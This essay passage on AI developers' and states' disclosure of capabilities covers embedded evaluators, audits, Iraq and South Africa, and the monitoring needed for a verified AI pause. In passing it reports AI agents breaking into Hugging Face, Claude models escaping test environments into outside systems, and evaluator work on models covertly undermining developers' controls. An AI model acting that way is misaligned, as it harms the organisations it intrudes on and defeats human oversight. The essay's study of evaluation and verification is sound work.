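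Anthropic and OpenAI went further in August 2025, when they tested each other's public models and both published the results. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned overall as its own, but saw concerning behaviour in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well on tests that tried to get around their built-in safeguards.

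A rival has an incentive to look for faults, so its test is better evidence than a developer's own. The exchange also resembled conditional disclosure, because each company opened its models to a competitor that was doing the same. But neither risked much, because the models were already public and both companies had released newer ones, which they said were improved, by the time the results appeared.

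### Did rivals follow Anthropic in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this. Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), saying they were encouraged that companies were calling for outside evaluation. The letter linked to posts on the subject by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. By the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or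 evaluator.

Either unraveling or damage control could have produced these pledges. One leading developer moved first and its rivals followed within weeks, which fits the theory. But the first two companies to move had both just been through embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. A developer already under suspicion gains little from silence. In the five-score example, if buyers already think a model is a 1, its developer loses nothing by letting inspectors in.

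The incidents also changed what outsiders wanted to see. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for signs that they covertly work against their developers. It would gain business from embedded evaluation, but its argument fits the earlier point that a certificate for one model doesn't cover the others a developer may be using internally.

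Pledges are easy to make, so what the companies did next is a better test. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The open letter had asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Evaluators with inside access were already working with the company by early December, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

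The companies and evaluators also argued over who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

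Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over full reports and only wanted confidential information redacted. Another person with knowledge of such dealings told Reuters that what developers see as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Letting outsiders judge that risk can therefore mean exposing the intellectual property.

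### What can OpenAI's evaluators see and publish?

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A limit on the work or its publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and what employees say needs its attestation or independent proof |
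| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems | A narrower alignment assessment than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

This is much less than Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive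 conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the stronger promise from September. A weak industry-wide commitment can do some harm by giving a company an easier standard to say it has met.

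CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, employees who are afraid to talk are a weaker source of evidence about what a company has left out of its disclosures.

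The most promising term may be one about refusals. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its findings and report if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told it. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 requests, two of which would expose real trade secrets and one a bad result. If OpenAI refuses those three and the evaluator reports it, a reader who knows these proportions will put the chance that any one refusal hides bad news at one in three. That chance is high enough to make refusing unattractive, so a developer with nothing bad to hide has a reason to refuse as little as possible.

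The public won't, however, see Transluce's results on models used only inside OpenAI. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on bad results. Customers can't infer anything from the omission, because good results would be left out too.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, and its work at OpenAI follows this design. One claim is that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert the company's controls during internal use. As with other upper-bound evidence, failing to find a counterexample is only as convincing as the search was thorough. Apollo assigned six people to the task for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce planned to start its pilot in early December and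 continue into January, so in December 2026 both pilots were still commitments to produce evidence.

### Does silence cost a developer anything?

Job candidates may be one audience that rewards good conduct. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

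Skilled researchers are scarce and well informed, so they may well be a more sceptical audience than ordinary customers. But the account comes from a chief executive praising his own company's strategy. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whether or not it influenced them, which would mislead Anthropic's rivals about how much recruits care about it.

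OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track and pace progress, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Other developers could calculate the same figure for their own models, so it would be hard for them to claim they have no evidence to disclose. If customers and regulators started asking for it, we could test the theory again by seeing whether rivals publish theirs. The figures would be comparable only if everyone used the same text, and a developer might not want competitors to know exactly how fast it is improving.

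Legal pressure has been more visible. California sued OpenAI in the week that the company announced its evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit over known incidents punishes a company for what it did, not for what it failed to prove. It could even make developers more reluctant to record incidents that a court might later see.

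### When does a legal duty work better?

Waiting for voluntary disclosure makes most sense when the people who would be harmed are also the ones who reward openness, and with dangerous capabilities they often are not.

Suppose a thorough inspection costs a developer $2 million, and one in 50 of the models that developers disclose nothing about has a flaw that would cause $500 million of damage to other people. Inspecting 50 such models costs $100 million and prevents $500 million of damage. No developer will volunteer for inspection, because each would pay $2 million and the savings would go to others. A legal duty to inspect would therefore be worthwhile even if customers knew exactly what to infer from a developer's silence.

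A duty also helps when safety depends on everyone complying. Amodei has argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If each of the Accord's six signatories independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its commitments, the chance that all six do is about 53 percent.

A duty to disclose has to include testing, because a duty that covers only existing results gives developers a reason not to look for bad ones. Somebody also has to check what developers report. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers training data disclosure, warns that existing agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading reports. It recommends against requiring disclosures that nobody can yet verify, unless the law also creates a way to verify them. Without verification, a dishonest developer can leave out bad news that an honest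 one has to publish.

Voluntary pilots may still be the better choice while nobody knows what to require. OpenAI fairly points out that standards don't yet exist, and comparing four different agreements is a reasonable way to find out which terms work. But this is a stronger case for a few months of experiments than for a permanent system in which developers set the terms.

### What do the existing rules add?

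California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers AI they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what would count as a violation. The fines make promises more meaningful, but they also give developers a reason to promise less. A developer that says only that it "may consider" pausing probably can't be caught breaking its word, as it could be if it had committed to pausing at a precise threshold. The fine is also small. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about two days of that spending.

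In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. They must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, which makes difficult subjects harder to avoid. The audience also differs from California's, because a developer can tell the AI Office in confidence what it would not want a rival to read. But customers can't draw conclusions from a gap in a document they never see, so they depend on the regulator to notice it.

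The White House Accord goes beyond written policies by adding an outside auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, and signatories choose their own examiners. OpenAI has cited it as a reason for its agreements with the four evaluators, so it may have had some effect. However, Altman made his stronger pledge more than two weeks before the signing.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom, the rules would require embedded evaluators and tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Developers would also have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as releasing them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports objections from safety experts, who think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and from members of Congress who want to ban superintelligent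 AI.

A developer's willingness to accept restrictions can depend heavily on whether its rivals face them too. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. A company that waits alone falls behind, so it will accept a much longer delay if its competitors have to wait as well. It will also accept burdensome inspections more readily if its competitors face them.

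### Turning statements into audited evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors examine non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards. Its premise is that publishing more isn't enough on its own, because some details should remain confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal models, its computing and how it makes safety decisions, which addresses the weakness of certifying one model at a time.

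The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, though at the second level they see more private information and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A developer that wants to prove it has no stronger model in reserve would need an audit close to the fourth level.

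Publishing audit levels could make a developer's silence more informative. If three leading developers had second-level audits and a fourth had only a first-level one, customers would know to ask the fourth why. But a level measures how sure the auditors are, not how safe the company is. Careful auditors may find serious faults, so customers also need to see their conclusions. These should expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which Brundage and colleagues think can happen within days or weeks.

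Government purchasing departments could require an audit, and insurers could ask for one before covering AI risks. Developers without an audit would then be refused or charged more, so they would have a reason to get one even if ordinary customers did not notice it was missing. To stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises company accountants in the United States. Several of the proposal's contributors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including Apollo, METR and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organisations also stand to gain from demand for audits.

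AI could reduce the labour of auditing and protect secrets by summarising material too sensitive for the auditors to read, but experience so far suggests caution. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

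## Have states revealed what they could prove?

States may risk more by staying silent than developers do, because they may face sanctions or an invasion rather than a loss of customers. States with good news should therefore be especially keen to prove it. In the early 1990s, Iraq and South Africa both got rid of weapons that had alarmed other countries, but only South Africa convinced outsiders that it had done so.

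### Iraq and its two audiences

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations kept sanctions on Iraq until it gave up its weapons of mass destruction under inspection. Duelfer (2010), a former UN inspector who led the search for these weapons after the 2003 invasion, recalls that Saddam Hussein tested the inspectors from the start. Iraq gave them minimal access and handed over only the most obvious missiles and chemical weapons. Within weeks, it barred them from sites known to contain weapons materials.

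The American and British governments later took this behaviour as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons. This sceptical inference was wrong, because Iraq had no militarily significant stocks when American forces occupied Baghdad in April 2003.

The inference failed mainly because Iraq wanted to influence Iran as well as the UN. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and PBS reported that Saddam and his advisers believed these weapons had helped them win. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's team found that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about whether he still had them, mainly to deter Iran. An armed Iraq would have obstructed the inspectors to hide its weapons from the UN, but a disarmed Iraq would also have obstructed them, so that Iran would think it was armed.

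Suppose outsiders at first think Iraq is equally likely to be armed or disarmed, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 95 percent of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors only 5 percent of the time, obstruction should make outsiders 95 percent sure that Iraq is armed. But if fear of Iran would make a disarmed Iraq obstruct inspectors 80 percent of the time, obstruction should make outsiders only 54 percent sure.

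Iraq couldn't easily have solved this by telling the UN in private. The Security Council would have had to lift the sanctions publicly, and Iran would have understood why.

Iraq also needed upper-bound evidence, which it would have struggled to provide even with full cooperation. It had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and the regime avoided keeping written records. Duelfer's team searched the occupied country for more than a year and still reported a small possibility that some weapons remained, as the Iraq Inquiry noted.

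The theory also assumes that the sender knows its own type. Many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* quotes a report that Iraqi scientists, fearing for their lives, always promised that the next wonder weapon was nearly ready, so even Saddam had some doubt about the truth. A government whose AI researchers are afraid to report failure could similarly overestimate its own models.

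The evidence about Saddam's motives is weaker than the evidence about his stockpiles. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the first part of the Duelfer report, concludes that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. It calls Iran the "pre-eminent motivator" of this policy, but Duelfer found no formal written plan to rebuild them. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) criticises how investigators questioned Saddam. If he did intend to rebuild, proof that Iraq had no weapons in 2002 would have revealed little about what it would have five years later.

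### South Africa's six bombs

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were already checking how much nuclear material it had.

Few people would doubt a state that admits to having built nuclear weapons. It was much harder for South Africa to prove that its declaration was complete, meaning that it had no other weapons or hidden uranium. The IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to its team, and South Africa let them visit former weapons facilities, talk to people who had worked there and inspect the shafts it had dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert. Inspectors also used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium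 it could have made, and compared the estimate with what South Africa had declared.

In September 1993, six months after the announcement and almost two years after inspections began, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued. This was not quite proof, because South Africa had destroyed its weapon designs and many other documents before the announcement, and nobody could account for every kilogram the plant had processed. If a plant made 1,000 kg and inspectors can estimate its output only to within 3 percent, 30 kg could be missing, which is more than the 25 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

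South Africa had more to gain from openness than Iraq did. It wanted to end its international isolation, and the threats that had led it to build the weapons were fading, so it no longer had a rival to deter, as Iraq had in Iran. Even so, it kept the former programme secret for more than a year and a half after joining the treaty.

Uranium is physical, so a hidden stock leaves a gap in the accounts if the records are good enough. A state can copy an AI model without leaving a gap, so inspectors would have to rely on records of computing instead.

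### When is a secret worth revealing?

Iraq and South Africa had to prove that they lacked weapons, but a state may also have a secret weapon it could use to impress a rival. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) describe a trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it will work in a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the rival could counter it.

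An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a secret capability would be worth 10 in a war and the chance of war is 10 percent, so its expected value is 1. Revealing it would gain the state 0.6 in better terms from the rival. If the rival would certainly counter the capability once it was revealed, the state would lose 1 to gain 0.6, so it keeps the secret. If the rival has only a 50 percent chance of countering it, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the state does better by revealing it. The same is true if the rival would certainly counter it but the state could recover half the lost value with a substitute.

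During the Cold War, the United States revealed a threat without giving away how it worked. In January 1986, the US Navy published a strategy for attacking Soviet submarines in a war, including those that carried nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union could see that its submarines were in danger, but the strategy didn't explain exactly how the Americans would find them.

The same reasoning suggests that a state would hide which software flaws its AI has already found. It would have less reason to hide a general ability to find new ones quickly, because a rival can't fix flaws that nobody has found yet. However, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate whether such disclosures might spread technology. A rival that learns what an AI system can do also learns what is worth trying to build.

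### What could a state show about its AI?

A state would have different secrets to protect depending on what it wanted to prove:

| Subject | What a state could show | What it might want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| National models | Test results from a sealed inspection | Weights, training methods and weaknesses, or the results themselves if it lags behind |
| Military uses | Exercises, or logs of human approval for each attack | How fast its systems make decisions, and how to fool them |
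| Computing | Declared data centres and the number of chips in them | Smaller sites, and chips obtained despite export controls |

A state that hid smaller sites or smuggled chips couldn't prove an upper limit on its capability, but companies are trying to make narrower claims provable. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) gives the example of proving that a set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones. Another claim might be that the model running on those chips is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo is building a pilot system, and a second company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat such checks and publish the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in this work, and a pilot on one rack of chips falls far short of a national inspection.

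### What have the United States and China disclosed?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have started talking about AI, but their public agreements don't yet include proof of what their AI can do. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the dialogue took place during trade talks in September 2026. Later that month, the two countries agreed to continue it and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

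US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The exchange would reveal how each country tests its models, but not necessarily the results.

After the summit, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and President Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

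Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the summit included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

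The promise is also too vague to check. An officer who has two seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision, but may accept whatever the machine recommends. The two sides would have to agree on which decisions count and how much time and information a person needs. Even then, a log of 1,000 properly approved attacks wouldn't prove that no other system attacks without approval.

The incident channel is more practical, but it is meant for reporting incidents rather than disclosing capabilities. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says he thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He says both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. A state may report a break-in because the other side will probably discover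 it anyway, but that gives it no reason to reveal the capability of a model that hasn't caused an incident.

An incident report can also be cheap talk. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power station, the US government would call it an accident even if it had been deliberate. Logs of the agent's instructions and actions would be better evidence, and an AI inspector might be able to check them without exposing the model. China would still need assurance that nobody had altered the logs.

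External audits might eventually give Washington evidence it could show China. Companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the milestones they announced don't include sharing any findings with China.

### Verified restraint has a clock

If the two countries agreed to a verified pause in AI development, the pause could become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their most capable AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months, which in the model doubles research capacity every year.

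If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because at first it learns mostly from the leader's advances, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. After complying for 24 months, it would need 5.7 months, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

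Gan combines this with a game in which a pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and one that is caught gets 1 because its rival resumes racing. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5, and therefore p ≥ 0.32.

Monitoring detects a cheat at random moments, on average m times a month. Within a response window of w months, the chance of catching the cheat is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The window must therefore be at least 27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.9 months.

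| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The pause becomes less valuable than a race after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, which cheap AI labour might achieve, extends this limit to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as an example, calls for a five-year pause.

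Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing, could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement would then be impossible at the original cost of monitoring, but halving that cost would make one possible at the start.

At the level of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of escaping detection until it is too late. A whole window without an alarm therefore gives the leader little reassurance. If it initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the follower is cheating, it should still think there is a 7 percent chance afterward. To catch nine out of ten cheats in time, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 each at the start of the pause, far more than the 1.5 they gain from pausing.

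Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's main scenario, a leader that resumed work on schedule after 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that milestone first were all that mattered, the follower's cheating wouldn't be decisive. The timing also depends on the stock of chips continuing to grow. A pause that also froze the follower's computing would stop its catch-up time from shrinking, but inspectors would then have to find almost all of its chips.

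The game counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman saw as the main obstacle to arms control. If the secrets exposed by inspections also lowered each country's payoff by 0.5, each would spend at most 1 on monitoring. The response window would then have to be at least 10.3 months, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile in less than six months.
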